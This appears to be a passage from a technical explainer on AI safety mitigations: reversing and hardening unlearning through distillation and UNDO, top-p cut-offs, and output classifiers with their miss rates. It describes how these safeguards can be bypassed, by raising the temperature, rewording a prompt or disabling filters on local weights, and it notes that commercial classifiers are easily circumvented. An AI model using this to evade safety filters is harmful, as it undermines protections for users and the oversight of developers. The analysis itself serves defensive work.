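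Two models can therefore give almost the same probabilities and still differ in what their weights contain. Even a perfect measurement of how likely a tuned model is to produce harmful output would not show how easily further training could bring the behaviour back.

The experiment also suggests a way to make unlearning harder to reverse. Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues suppressed the unwanted ability with each of the three unlearning methods above, then distilled each resulting model into a student with random weights. The students were much more resistant to relearning than their teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The benefit depended on the quality of the unlearning. On arithmetic, the maximum-entropy method left 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction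 and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left 62% and 6.8%, and distillation improved its robustness less.

Distillation removes hidden abilities more than it lowers output probabilities. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would give every completion the same probability, so if the teacher still answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times, the student would too.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

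new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

The fraction α controls how much of the old network is lost, and β sets the size of the noise. (This β is not the KL penalty coefficient.) Distillation then repairs the damage by training the copy on the unlearned model's outputs. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but required more training to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

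The results were weaker on a more realistic task, removing knowledge related to biological and cyber threats from Gemma-2-2B. The removed knowledge was harder to relearn, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little distillation, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pre-training data.

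*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student model can match its teacher on the main measure and still lack abilities that matter in use. A developer who distils a model to remove one ability would therefore have to check whether the student had accidentally lost others.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Sampling settings can set a token's probability to exactly zero, which training cannot do. The top-p cut-off used in the mathematics experiments keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach its threshold and sets the rest to zero.

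For one harmful request, a model might begin a refusal with probability 97%, a harmful answer with probability 0.2%, and each of 28 other openings with probability 0.1%. With a cut-off of 0.95, the refusal alone reaches the threshold, so the sampler never draws the harmful opening, however often someone asks. The table shows how this changes with other settings. The software applies the temperature before the cut-off, as is usual. In the bottom row, a different wording of the request lowers the refusal to 90% and raises the harmful opening to 2%, and the remaining 8% is again split among openings with 0.1% each.

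| Temperature | Cut-off | Wording | Refusal before cut-off | Harmful opening before cut-off | Harmful opening after cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | original | 97% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.98 | original | 97% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1.1 | 0.95 | original | 94.6% | 0.34% | 0.36% |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | original | 76.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.95 | changed | 90% | 2% | 2.1% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 brings the harmful opening back, because the refusal's probability then falls just below 95% and the sampler adds the next most likely token. The harmful opening is then slightly more likely than it would be without a cut-off, because the sampler divides the removed tokens' probability among those that remain.

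Removing one opening does not necessarily remove the harmful answer. The cut-off truncates a completion only if at least one of its tokens falls outside the permitted set. A harmful answer might begin with the same word as a refusal and branch off later, at a point where the refusal has a probability of 94% and the harmful continuation 6%, and both stay in the permitted set. To be sure that the cut-off has truncated a behaviour on a given prompt, a developer would have to check every sequence of tokens that produces it.

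Top-p also ranks tokens only by probability. If a prompt makes the harmful opening 96% likely, a cut-off of 0.95 removes the refusal instead and makes the harmful opening nearly certain.

Cutting off unlikely tokens also makes useful outputs less varied. Along with the bad tokens, the sampler removes unusual but good wordings, and possibly the first step of a correct but unlikely solution. A stricter cut-off blocks more harmful openings but also removes more variety, and greedy decoding removes the most because it leaves only one answer to each prompt. The developer also has to control the sampling settings. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can disable the cut-off, and some services let customers choose the temperature.

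### Checking the answer before the user sees it

An output classifier is a separate model that scores a finished answer and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. If it always scores the same text the same way, the system gives every flagged answer a probability of exactly zero. Training on a filtered target aims for the same kind of distribution. Harmful answers that the classifier misses keep all the probability the language model gave them.

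The risk that remains for a prompt is

residual risk = harm probability × miss rate

If a model produces harmful answers with probability 10⁻⁴ and an output filter misses 1% of them, one answer in a million will be harmful and reach the user. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty would need about a hundred times as much training to achieve the same reduction, according to the 1/t pattern derived earlier.

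The miss rate in the formula must be the rate for the harmful answers this model gives to this prompt. Developers usually measure the miss rate on harmful texts from elsewhere, which may contain a different mix. The numbers in the next table are invented.

| Kind of harmful answer | Miss rate | Share of the test collection | Share of the model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 0.5% | 99% | 10% |
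| Subtle | 50% | 1% | 90% |

The average miss rate is 1% on the test collection but 45% on the model's own answers. The residual risk is then 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 45 times what the developer calculated.

Preference tuning makes such a mismatch likely. The harmful answers that remain after tilting are mainly those the reward model rated highly, so a classifier trained on similar judgements will tend to miss them. A prompt can also change both the probability of a harmful answer and the rate at which the classifier misses harmful answers. If a new wording raises the first to 10% and the second to 50%, 5% of all answers are harmful and get through.

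Rathi and Radford note that people have found easy ways around the classifiers that protect commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues likewise expect input classifiers, which screen requests instead of answers, to reduce successful attacks substantially but not stop them all. A classifier, like a sampling cut-off, works only while the operator keeps it on, so it cannot protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

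A classifier blocks useful outputs when it raises false alarms. In the earlier example of a service with 30 harmful answers among 3 billion a day, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would block about 3 million harmless answers to catch those 30. A stricter threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. Running the classifier only on conversations flagged by a first test that uses less compute reduces false alarms, but any harmful answer that the first test misses reaches the user.
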